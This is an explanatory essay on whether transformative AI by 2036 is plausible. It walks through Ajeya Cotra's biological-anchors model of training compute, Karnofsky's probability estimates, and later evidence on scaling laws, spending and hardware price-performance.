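# Is transformative AI by 2036 plausible? The argument from affordable training compute

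## The claim about 2036 and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI and has produced several long studies of when transformative AI might arrive. In November 2021, its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, wrote in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that transformative AI by 2036 seemed "plausible and concretely imaginable", though not "a good default expectation".

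One of his two grounds was a 2020 draft report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, known as "Bio Anchors". Cotra estimated how much computation it might take to train a transformative system and when somebody could afford it. In some of her scenarios, that happens by 2036.

Karnofsky's other reason was that he knew AI researchers who found those scenarios more than plausible, because they doubted that anyone would need such enormous amounts of computation and thought the report's lowest estimates deserved more weight. He does not name them in the passage, and he reports their intuitions, which a reader cannot check. His earlier summary of the report, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives slightly more detail. It mentions technical reviewers who believed that the most important tasks would take less computation to train on than Cotra assumed.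 He does not say whether these are the same people.

He also thought the report slightly understated the case for 2036, because it was hard to tell where the boom in AI investment would lead. Profitable applications could attract more money, which could speed up work on chips and algorithms, and better chips and algorithms could make more applications profitable.

"Plausible" here means a probability of 10% or more, which was Karnofsky's estimate for transformative AI by 2036. He could sympathise with someone who said 40 to 50%, but had little sympathy for a figure below 10% or above 50%. The range is deliberately wide because he used the report to judge which probabilities a person could reasonably defend, and did not think it could identify a most likely year. For later dates, he gave a probability of 50% by 2060, with sympathy for anything from 25 to 75%, and two in three by 2100.

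These figures are judgements informed by Cotra's model rather than outputs of it. Karnofsky explains, for instance, that he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most topics he would translate that feeling into a probability of 60 or 65%, but here he lowered it to 50% because he thought so large a claim carried a burden of proof. His lower bound for 2036 is also well above the bottom of the range in Cotra's report, which *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists as 2% on conservative inputs, 18% as a best guess and 45% on aggressive inputs.

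Besides Cotra's report, Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* cites a survey of AI researchers that implied roughly a 20% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2036, and a calculation that gave 8% based on little more than how long people have been trying to build such systems and how much they have put into the effort. Karnofsky conceded that no robust expert consensus supported the 10% figure, but added that none contradicted it.

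A probability of "at least 10%" is hard to test. If 2036 passes without transformative AI, that won't refute an estimate of 10%, and it will be only weak evidence against an estimate of 50%. The estimate's inputs are much easier to check, and researchers have since been measuring several of them.

Karnofsky attached three reservations to the claim:

- Some tasks have a long horizon, meaning that a model must work for a long time before it can learn whether it did well. If training has to consist of such tasks, he found it hard to imagine enough computation by 2036.
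- Even with plenty of computation, fifteen years might be too short to assemble the right data and environments (the settings, simulated or real, in which a model practises).
- A completely different way of building AI, perhaps one that neuroscience inspires, could make giant training runs unnecessary. He saw no particular reason to expect it within fifteen years.

The last of these differs from the other two because a new approach would make an early date more likely, and Karnofsky doesn't count on one. The case for 2036 therefore has to rest on roughly the methods that existed in 2021.

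### Where the date came from

The year 2036 has no technical significance. It comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (6 May 2016), in which Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI "within the next 20 years" at 10% or more. He called that view moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a maximally thorough investigation would arrive at 1% or more. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra described the deadline as "a little arbitrary". Fifteen years were left when Karnofsky restated the claim in 2021, and ten are left now, in October 2026.

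Karnofsky based the original 10% mostly on long conversations with a few technical advisers, among them Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic. He acknowledged that these advisers were close friends and not a representative sample of researchers. The price of computation had little to do with the estimate. He also looked at expert surveys, but distrusted them because the respondents seemed to be answering off the cuff, and at forecasts of when computers would match the brain's processing power, which he thought offered little to go on.

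The probability estimate came before the model. Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy already suspected the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was at least 10%, and that pinning down that case was loosely a focus of her work. Because Open Philanthropy produced the study that supports its own view, that support counts for less than an outsider's would. But Cotra wrote down her assumptions and outside machine learning researchers reviewed them, whereas nobody could review the 2016 conversations.

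The threshold mattered because it affected Open Philanthropy's funding decisions. Cotra explained that if there was a decent story in which transformative AI could arrive in ten to twenty years, Open Philanthropy would put more resources into AI risk. It could also be specific about how to spend them, since existing institutions and designs might well be the ones that mattered. If there had been no plausible story for the next thirty years, she would have expected a shift towards slower investments, such as work with high school students.

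In 2021 this was an early date to take seriously. *Broad Timelines*, by the research group Forethought, draws on an essay by Helen Toner to describe how expectations have changed since then. Before ChatGPT, by its account, "short timelines" meant something like ten to twenty years, and people with long timelines saw no sign that human-level AI would arrive within thirty. Its example of a long timeline today is a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Karnofsky's claim was bold when he made it, and the same claim is now fairly cautious, at least for readers who take it to be about what AI systems can do.

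### What would count as transformative

That qualification matters because transformative AI is defined by its effects. The original definition is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky recognised that this left much to judgement and added three more specific descriptions, any one of which is enough. The first is that AI systems can perform every necessary function of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. The second is that they can do the jobs that made up most full-time employment, or more than half of all wages, in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of employing people. The third is that a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drives the transition directly.

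He meant this to be looser than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. A system could lack many human abilities and still transform the world by excelling in a few fields.

Cotra needed a more quantitative definition, so her report defines transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster. She told Filan that the economy now doubles about every 25 years and would then double every two and a half. Annual growth would rise from just under 3% to a little over 30%. The factor of ten is based on the industrial revolution, when, by her account, world growth rose from about 0.1% to about 1% a year.

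Karnofsky uses a third version in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, which he wrote for a general audience. It focuses on "PASTA", a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, meaning an AI or a collection of AIs that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA is narrower than AGI because it need not be able to do everything people do. It could still be transformative because the supply of human minds limits innovation. More ideas can lead to more and better AI systems, which produce more ideas in turn, and this loop can run much faster than the human population grows.

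The word "all" makes that definition demanding. Computers already contributed a lot to research in 2021, but according to Karnofsky they had not set off the loop because people still had to do some of the steps. If AI does nine tenths of the work on a new drug and humans do the rest at their old pace, the human share soon determines how long the drug takes. His probabilities are for something slightly weaker than the full definition. In *Are we trending toward transformative AI?*, on his blog Cold Takes, he gives more than a 10% chance that something "PASTA-like enough" to qualify as transformative will exist by 2036.

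Cotra's standard concerns what a model would do to the economy if people used it widely. Wide use takes time, so a system can be very capable well before it changes growth. Firms have to reorganise around a new tool, regulators may hold it back, and a laboratory that receives a hundred times as many good ideas still has to run the experiments. An impressive model is therefore not yet evidence of 30% growth, and growth statistics can stay ordinary after someone has trained a model that could change them.

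Much of the disagreement over how Cotra's forecast has aged comes from treating it as a forecast of different events. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) treats it as a forecast of AGI and finds that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Someone who uses the growth standard can accept every observation in the post about what AI systems do and still expect the tenfold acceleration in the 2040s.

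### The argument in one line

The computational argument starts from how developers build modern AI systems. A model contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers set them by running the model on data or experience and adjusting them slightly after each attempt. This process, called a training run, happens once per model and is expensive. Its cost depends on the size of the model and how long each attempt takes, so a million attempts at an hour-long task cost far more than a million attempts at a one-second task.

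Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP here means the total for the run, not the number per second. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten. Because the numbers are so large, people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A run of 10^26 FLOP is three orders of magnitude larger than GPT-3's.

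Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model. Forecasters in the tradition of Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil had asked when a computer as powerful as the human brain would cost $1,000 or $10,000, and generally expected human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objected, as she told Filan, that a person who owns such a computer still has to find the program to run on it. Training is the search for that program, so she set out to estimate how much computation it would take. Her anchors, the starting points for this estimate, are biological quantities such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. The resulting estimates are very uncertain, spanning about 22 orders of magnitude.

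Algorithms also improve. If researchers find methods that reach the same performance with a hundredth of the computation, a run of 10^26 FLOP achieves what would have taken 10^28 FLOP with the old methods. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical computation by the algorithmic gains since a base year, which is 2020 in Cotra's report.

With these terms the whole argument fits on a line. Training a transformative model becomes affordable in the year when

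**spending on one run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020 = training requirement**

where the requirement is the number of FLOP the job would have taken with the algorithms of 2020. (Astral Codex Ten counts the length of the run as a separate factor. Here it falls under spending, since using the same chips for longer costs more.)

Astral Codex Ten calls finding the date "a matter of simple division", and on a logarithmic scale it is. The number of years remaining is the gap between today's effective compute and the requirement, in orders of magnitude, divided by the orders of magnitude that effective compute gains each year. If, for illustration, the gap in late 2026 were six orders of magnitude and effective compute grew tenfold a year, the gap would close in six years, around 2032. If effective compute grew threefold a year, the gap would take about twelve and a half years to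 close, which is past 2036. A modest-looking disagreement about growth rates is therefore enough to change whether the gap closes by 2036, and so is a disagreement of a few orders of magnitude about the requirement.

The date when training a transformative model becomes affordable may not be the date when transformative AI arrives. The research organisation Epoch AI, in its explanation of the report, describes computation as a concrete proxy for the harder question of arrival, and Cotra used it that way. She told Filan that transformative AI could come earlier, because several specialised models might together transform the economy before anyone could afford to train a single general one. It could also come later, because the money might be available before the data and environments were. Karnofsky thought it unlikely that there would ever be one "master run" of the kind the calculation assumes.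 He expected many narrower systems to spread through the economy, improve, and at some point automate enough research between them to be transformative.

His claim about 2036 can still be compared with the formula term by term. The unnamed researchers dispute the right-hand side. If the requirement is lower than Cotra thought, the date comes sooner even without more spending. The investment boom raises the left-hand side, possibly through all three factors at once. Long-horizon tasks would raise the requirement, perhaps out of reach. The formula omits data and environments, so the two sides could meet in 2032 and nothing transformative might follow for years.

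## How much computation transformative AI might take to train

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) treats the human brain as proof that some finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence. From this she estimates how much computation researchers would have needed to train transformative AI with the algorithms and architectures of 2020, given two to five years to design the system.

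Five of her six anchors depend on how much computation a human brain performs each second.

### From the brain to the size of a model

The figure for the brain comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which estimates how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do what the brain does, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts.

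Carlsmith gave most weight to a method that counts events in the brain. A human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, and each carries roughly 0.1 to 1 signals per second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. How many FLOP this corresponds to depends on how much detail a computer has to reproduce, and he found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible. He put less weight on scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex, whose functions artificial systems can partly imitate. He also calculated an upper limit from the brain's energy use, since physics sets a minimum amount of energy for some operations.

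Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Such estimates can easily be too high, because it is easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than to show that less would not be. Carlsmith also suspected a bias toward low estimates, because the experts he spoke to may have been unusually sympathetic to them.

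*Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for a lower figure. It narrows the count to between 10^13 and 10^14 signals per second and concludes that 10^14 FLOP per second is "a very conservative upper bound". A commenter accepted the count but disputed the conclusion, because ordinary chips run neural circuits very differently from a brain.

Computers this powerful already existed in 2020. The V100, a chip then common in AI work, performed about 10^14 FLOP per second and cost around $10,000, so ten of them would match Carlsmith's central figure. But training a model takes far more computation than running it once. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that takes about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

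Cotra multiplied Carlsmith's figure for the brain by ten. She assumed that a transformative model would run on about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, because she judged the architectures of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain. This is a fairly generous judgement call. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, had found in a brief comparison that human technologies tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. Cotra thought the brain's computation per second was more like energy use than like the cost of manufacture, where the gap was larger.

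A subjective second is the amount of work a person does in one second, however long a machine takes to do it. People read three or four words per second, so a language model completes one subjective second each time it processes three or four words. A model that runs a thousand times faster than a person completes a thousand subjective seconds in each real second, but its speed doesn't change the computation needed for each subjective second.

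The next step is to estimate the number of parameters. A typical neural network uses 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input, which is called a forward pass. Cotra thought 0.1 to 10 forward passes per second would be enough for a model working at human speed. People speak two or three words per second and react to events in about a quarter of a second, and synapses fire at most a couple of times per second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters.

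Cotra settled on a ratio of about 30, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters. That is slightly fewer than the synapses in a human brain and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had. She leaned towards high ratios because a model with fewer parameters needs less data, so developers have a reason to keep the number down.

### The training formula

With these two numbers, the training requirement is

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

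where

- F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds
- P is the number of parameters
- K and α are constants, fitted to data, that describe how much more experience a model needs as it grows.

A model with P parameters needs K × P^α useful learning signals. Each signal takes H seconds of experience, and each second requires an amount of computation F. Cotra's worked example uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many signals.

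The effective horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. A model learning to predict the next word of a text gets feedback after every word, while one learning to run a company might have to wait years for it. The horizon can be shorter than the task. A game of Dota 2, a multiplayer battle game, takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota system played well after training with a horizon of only about two minutes, largely because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra was less sure of the horizon length than of any other input. She considered everything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and researchers still disagree about whether training on short tasks can produce the ability to do long ones.

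The formula leaves out the computation needed to run the training environment. Cotra expected this to be much less than the computation needed to run the model. That assumption is safe for text, where the environment is just a stream of words, but less obvious for a detailed simulated world.

Her worked example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Learning to play a new game well takes people several hours, and she assumes a horizon of one hour, so H = 3,600. For the size she chooses something between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with P = 3 × 10^9 and F = 10^11. The number of learning signals is then

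1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^10

and the training run takes

10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10^10 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

(The line in her report has 10^11 where the number of parameters should be, which would give about 4 × 10^26. Only 3 × 10^9 produces the result she states.)

At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a price Cotra called optimistic for 2020, the run would cost $200 million. The model would spend 65 billion hours, or more than seven million years, on video games. Cotra thought nobody had demonstrated such a model because it would have been very expensive and not particularly valuable.

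For a transformative model, with F = 10^16 and P = 3 × 10^14, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10^14 learning signals, or roughly two per parameter. Training would then require about 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP if the horizon is one second, 2 × 10^34 if it is an hour and 2 × 10^38 if it is a year.

The estimate of the brain's computation affects this result twice, because a model that performs more FLOP per second also has more parameters, and more parameters need more data. If the brain figure is ten times too high, the training requirement is about 60 times too high. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain covers four orders of magnitude, which alone produces a range of about seven orders of magnitude in the training requirement. Someone who accepts the LessWrong essay's 10^14 can therefore lower Cotra's numbers by nearly two orders of magnitude without disagreeing with her about anything else.

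### The six anchors

Cotra divided the possible horizons into three bands, each three orders of magnitude wide, and treated each band as a separate hypothesis. Three other ways of estimating the training requirement from biology bring the total to six anchors. Each weight in the table is her probability that the anchor describes the minimum computation needed with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
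|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^27 (10^28 after adjustment) | 5% |
| Short horizon | A model of 3 × 10^14 parameters, with a horizon between 1 second and 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a horizon between 1 and 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A model of 3 × 10^14 parameters, with a horizon between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
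| Long horizon | A model of 3 × 10^14 parameters, with a horizon between 12 days and 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as animal brains have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than all of these | None of the anchors is high enough | No estimate | 10% |

The medians are less precise than they look. The middle of the short-horizon band is about 32 seconds, and combining that with the other central values in the formula gives 2 × 10^32 FLOP, twenty times the median Cotra reports. The same calculation gives about seven times her median for the medium horizon and twice her median for the long one. Some of the difference may arise because she used probability distributions rather than single values, and the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians. Epoch AI's guide to the report gives slightly different figures of 10^32 FLOP for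 the short horizon and 10^37 for the long one, with weights of 15% and 20%. An order of magnitude is small compared with the full range of estimates, but it can move the date at which a particular anchor becomes affordable by a year or two.

Cotra regards the long-horizon anchor as the "naive default", and thinks it errs on the conservative side. She reasons that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and the standard training method, which adjusts the parameters by the same simple rule after every batch of data, is far less efficient. Developers might have to train a model to become a good learner, as evolution did with animals, and it could take months or years of experience to tell which of two models learns better. She gave an 80% probability that the amount of computation estimated by this anchor, or less, would be enough.

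She nevertheless gave the medium-horizon anchor the largest weight because she expected developers to find shortcuts. People can immediately reward behaviour that they know will help later, as parents do with homework, and they can break a long piece of reasoning into short steps that a model learns one at a time. Several researchers also told her they found it plausible that learning to predict what comes next would account for most of the training computation, which is the view behind the short-horizon anchor.

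The genome anchor starts from the observation that evolution searched through genomes rather than all possible brains, and genomes are far smaller. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes. If researchers could do the same, they would need data for 7.5 × 10^8 parameters instead of 3 × 10^14. Cotra doubted that anybody could quickly design such a system, since each parameter would have to account for millions of FLOP at each step instead of between 1 and 100. She also tested the idea on her video-game example. The mouse genome is about the same size as ours, so a mouse-like model that learns new games should cost only two or three million dollars to train. Researchers had tried to build models that learn this way and had little success, which she took as substantial evidence against the anchor. She found the anchor more plausible as a guide to how much of a normal model's training has to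 be long-horizon.

To estimate the computation performed over the course of evolution, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by the computation that all animals alive at a typical moment performed per second. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, and that 10^21 ancestors were alive at once. This gives 10^25 FLOP per second, and 10^41 FLOP in total.

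She thought 10^41 FLOP would very probably be enough, because machine learning already seemed much more efficient than natural selection. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. By her estimate, evolution used that much in less than a second. Natural populations were also far larger than an efficient search would need, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. She could see someone putting the chance that 10^41 FLOP is too little at 25% rather than 10%, but not at 50%. In her forecast, she assumed that if the requirement is higher than the evolution anchor, transformative AI will not arrive this century.

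The exact weights have little effect on the median of her forecast. Astral Codex Ten points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that the model's estimates barely change if one keeps only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. The weights matter more for the probability of transformative AI by 2036, which depends on the low end of the distribution. The two aggressive anchors, lifetime and short horizon, have a combined weight of 25%, and giving them more weight would noticeably raise the probability of early dates even if the median hardly moved.

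### Why the lifetime anchor got so little weight

The lifetime anchor is the simplest of the six. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP per second, the brain performs 10^24 FLOP in that time, only ten times as many as AlphaStar's training run used.

Cotra did not think a machine could match that, so she moved the median up by three orders of magnitude, a figure she called somewhat arbitrary. One reason was that models need a lot of experience. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. OpenAI's Dota system played for the equivalent of 200 lifetimes and AlphaStar for 10,000, and none of the three was close to transformative. Babies may also start with a lot that a model has to learn from scratch, such as a sense of how objects move or an aptitude for language.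 Finally, raising a child to adulthood is more like manufacturing a machine than running one, and Christiano's comparison suggested that human technologies are typically 1,000 to 100,000 times worse than nature at manufacture.

Even the higher figure of 10^27 seemed too low to her. She could see two ways it might be right. A transformative model might be thousands of times smaller than she assumed and need only a very short horizon, which would require human designs to be far more efficient than the brain. Or researchers might within a few years find a way to train a very large model on far less data than past trends imply, though she knew of no plausible way to do that.

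Her other objection to a median of 10^27 FLOP was economic. That median implied a substantial chance that a training run no bigger than AlphaStar's could have produced a transformative model, and a large chance that a run costing between $30 million and $1 billion could have. Many companies could afford such a run in 2020, but none had trained a transformative model, and AI was not earning as much as one would expect if they were close to doing so.

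Cotra used this argument to adjust the distributions for all six anchors, in a step she calls truncation:

- Below 10^23 FLOP, roughly the size of AlphaStar's run, she set the probability to zero.
- Between 10^23 and 10^27 she reduced it, by less and less as the requirement rises. A requirement of 10^25, which is halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, would keep about half its original probability.
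- Above 10^27 she made no change, because the absence of such a run was no evidence about whether it would work.

This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and less than 5% of each of the others'. It also raised the lifetime anchor's median from 10^27 to 10^28, which is why the table has two figures. Cotra then allowed for the lost probability when she set the weights by hand. She describes the loss as almost a factor of two against the lifetime anchor, but a 30% loss alone would only reduce a weight of, say, 7% to about 5%.

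The economic argument is strongest for the smallest runs. AlphaStar cost about a million dollars, and it is hard to believe that everybody missed a chance to make a fortune for that amount. The argument is weaker for a $1 billion run, because a company would invest that much only with good reason to expect a return, and in 2020 few people outside the field had much idea what a larger language model could do. Cotra's sliding scale reflects this, and she accepts that markets are not always efficient. The cut-off also depends on the date. By 2022, according to Epoch AI, Google had trained a language model called PaLM using about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so anyone repeating the truncation today would have evidence from much larger runs.

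### How the data assumption has held up

Researchers have since learned more about K and α, the constants that determine how much data a model needs, than about the formula's other inputs. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that developers with more computation get the best results by increasing parameters and data at the same rate. The leading view in 2020 had been that they should spend most of the extra computation on a bigger model and relatively little on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues based the finding on over 400 language models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text. In Cotra's notation, it makes α about 1 instead of 0.8. To test it, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher and four times the training data. Chinchilla used the same amount of computation as Gopher and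 performed better on a wide range of tasks.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the earlier work was wrong because it extrapolated from the early stages of training, which made large models trained for a short time look better than they were. The correction led to a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on only one or two per parameter.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect data to grow in proportion to parameters. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* draws them from statistical learning theory, which studies how many examples a model needs to generalise. The exact numbers are less certain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the original data, disputed the confidence intervals reported by Hoffmann and colleagues.

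The change in α affects Cotra's estimates surprisingly little. Her constants and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter agree for a model of about 4 billion parameters, and the difference grows slowly with model size. At 3 × 10^14 parameters, the newer rule gives 6 × 10^15 tokens and hers gives 6.5 × 10^14 learning signals. The newer figure is about nine times as large if each token counts as one signal, but only three times as large if a signal is a full subjective second of reading, or about three tokens. The correction raises the requirement by at most an order of magnitude, which is small compared with the gap of more than three orders of magnitude between neighbouring horizon bands. It doesn't affect the lifetime and evolution anchors, since neither uses the formula.

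The newer results also provide a check on the short-horizon anchor. A standard approximation is that training a language model takes six FLOP per parameter per token. For 3 × 10^14 parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, that comes to 1.1 × 10^31 FLOP, almost exactly Cotra's median for the short horizon. The match is partly luck, because a language model gets a signal after every token and so belongs at the very bottom of the short-horizon band, where Cotra's formula gives 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP. Still, the two methods differ by less than a factor of two. If 10^31 is badly wrong, the error is probably in the assumed model size or horizon, because this check supports the arithmetic that connects them to the total.

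Developers now often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, but this isn't evidence that the minimum requirement has gone up, so current models don't settle the value of α. The 20-token rule minimises a model's errors for a fixed training budget. Developers deliberately exceed it because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run, which matters to a company with millions of users.

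All of this evidence comes from text prediction, where the horizon is as short as possible. Longer horizons usually involve reinforcement learning, in which a model acts in an environment and learns from rewards. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) studied models of different sizes trained on several games, including Dota 2, and on a toy problem with an adjustable horizon. The experience needed again followed a power law in model size. In the toy problem, a longer horizon mostly changed the power law's multiplier rather than its exponent. Cotra's formula has the same form, with H as a multiplier and α independent of H.

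However, the multiplier did not grow in proportion to the horizon. According to *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, an Alignment Forum discussion of the result, the experience required is the sum of a fixed part that depends on the task and a part that grows with the horizon. Long horizons therefore require less experience than proportional growth would imply. But the toy problem left out the possibility that rewards are rare as well as late, which could increase the experience required.

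Nobody has tested these relationships anywhere near the scale at which Cotra uses them. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) predicted the results of training runs with up to 100 times more computation than the experiments behind their predictions. They studied two games, and they write that reinforcement learning still has no guiding principle for predictable scaling. Cotra's medium- and long-horizon estimates assume this kind of training, and their medians are more than ten orders of magnitude above the computation used to train GPT-3.

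Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses the scaling laws of language models, without any comparison to the brain, to bound the training computation needed for human-level performance on a transformative task. Its other three inputs, investment, hardware price-performance and algorithmic progress, are much the same as Cotra's.

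## How large a training run can be paid for and built by 2036

Spending and FLOP per dollar, the first two factors in the affordability formula, determine how many FLOP a training run can use. A developer with enough money also needs chips, electricity to run them, and enough time to finish before better hardware and methods make the run obsolete.

### Cotra's forecasts for spending and price

When Cotra wrote her report, the most expensive published training run was AlphaStar's, at about $1 million. She forecast that somebody would spend $1 billion on a single run by 2025. This would require spending to double every six months, which she understood to be the recent pace. Companies such as Google already had the money.

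Cotra expected much slower growth after that. Hadshar quotes her reasoning in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The largest AI companies had $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and a market value about ten times as high. Cotra thought they could borrow 10 to 50% of that value for a project that might produce transformative AI, so by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one. Salaries, data and smaller experiments could bring the project's total cost to between two and ten times that of the final training run, so she estimated that about $100 billion would be available for the final run in 2040.

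If spending grows from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, it doubles about every two years. The doubling time in Hadshar's own list of inputs is 2.5 years, but the difference is small by 2036, when the largest run would cost about $45 billion at the faster rate and $21 billion at the slower rate.

Cotra also capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. Her precedents were the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. At her assumed GDP growth of 3% a year, the cap would be roughly $340 billion in 2036 (in 2020 dollars), far above her spending forecast for that year.

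Cotra put price-performance at about 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020 and assumed it would double every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold improvement. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists where the first 20 years of gains might come from: a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors, a factor of 6 from designing chips for deep learning, and three factors of 2 from chips getting cheaper as the industry matures. Together these make a 144-fold gain, or a doubling every 2.8 years. Cotra considered her price forecasts the ones most likely to be "knowably mistaken", since she had not interviewed any hardware experts.

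In 2022 Cotra raised her estimate of how much computation a dollar would buy in 2025 almost tenfold, from 4 × 10^17 FLOP to 3.8 × 10^18. Her reference chip was already being replaced in 2020, and its successor offered two to three times as much computation per dollar. Large companies also paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, and they now got about half of a chip's theoretical speed out of it rather than a third. However, she became a little less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025, because a market downturn had hit technology companies hard.

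### How the forecasts compare with the record

Hadshar compares Cotra's numbers with those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. Just over 30 of the superforecasters answered the questions on computation. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest run in 2024 was $35 million. Their forecasts for 2050 imply that spending would then double only every 8.4 years, while FLOP per dollar would double every 4.1 years from 7 × 10^17 in 2024.

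Extending those trends to 2036 gives a run that costs $94 million and uses about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took that much computation in 2025, so the forecasters expected a run that large about eleven years too late.

The forecasters made some clear mistakes. Many applied a modest multiplier to the current cost of a run, which several believed had been stuck at around $10 million. One team noticed that five of its eight members had used outdated data and so predicted compute prices worse than those already available. The price question also asked about retail prices, which explains most of the gap with Cotra's revised figure. The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, and Hadshar points out that by 2023 the most expensive run had already passed their forecast for 2024. Putting their median inputs into Cotra's model moved the median date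 for transformative AI from 2050 to around 2090, and their forecast of slow growth in spending was the biggest reason.

Cotra came closer, although how close depends on what Grok 4 cost. Developers rarely publish what they pay for computation, but the price can be roughly estimated for the newest hardware. The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates to be equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. It draws close to a gigawatt (GW) of power. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at most, so at 40% of that speed the site could deliver 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. A typical one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, according to Epoch AI's cost model. That is about 2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, though the true figure could easily be half or twice as much.

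At that price, Grok 4's training run would have cost $250 million. The actual cost was probably higher because the hardware of 2025 was older, and $500 million is a reasonable upper estimate. Somebody may have spent $1 billion on an unpublished run by the end of 2025, as Cotra expected, but no known run cost that much.

| Input | Cotra | Tournament median | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | Roughly $250–500 million in 2025 |
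| Later growth in that cost | 1.4× a year | 1.1× a year | 3.5× a year |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 in 2025, later raised to 3.8 × 10^18 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | Roughly 2 × 10^18 in 2026 |
| Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years since 2023 |

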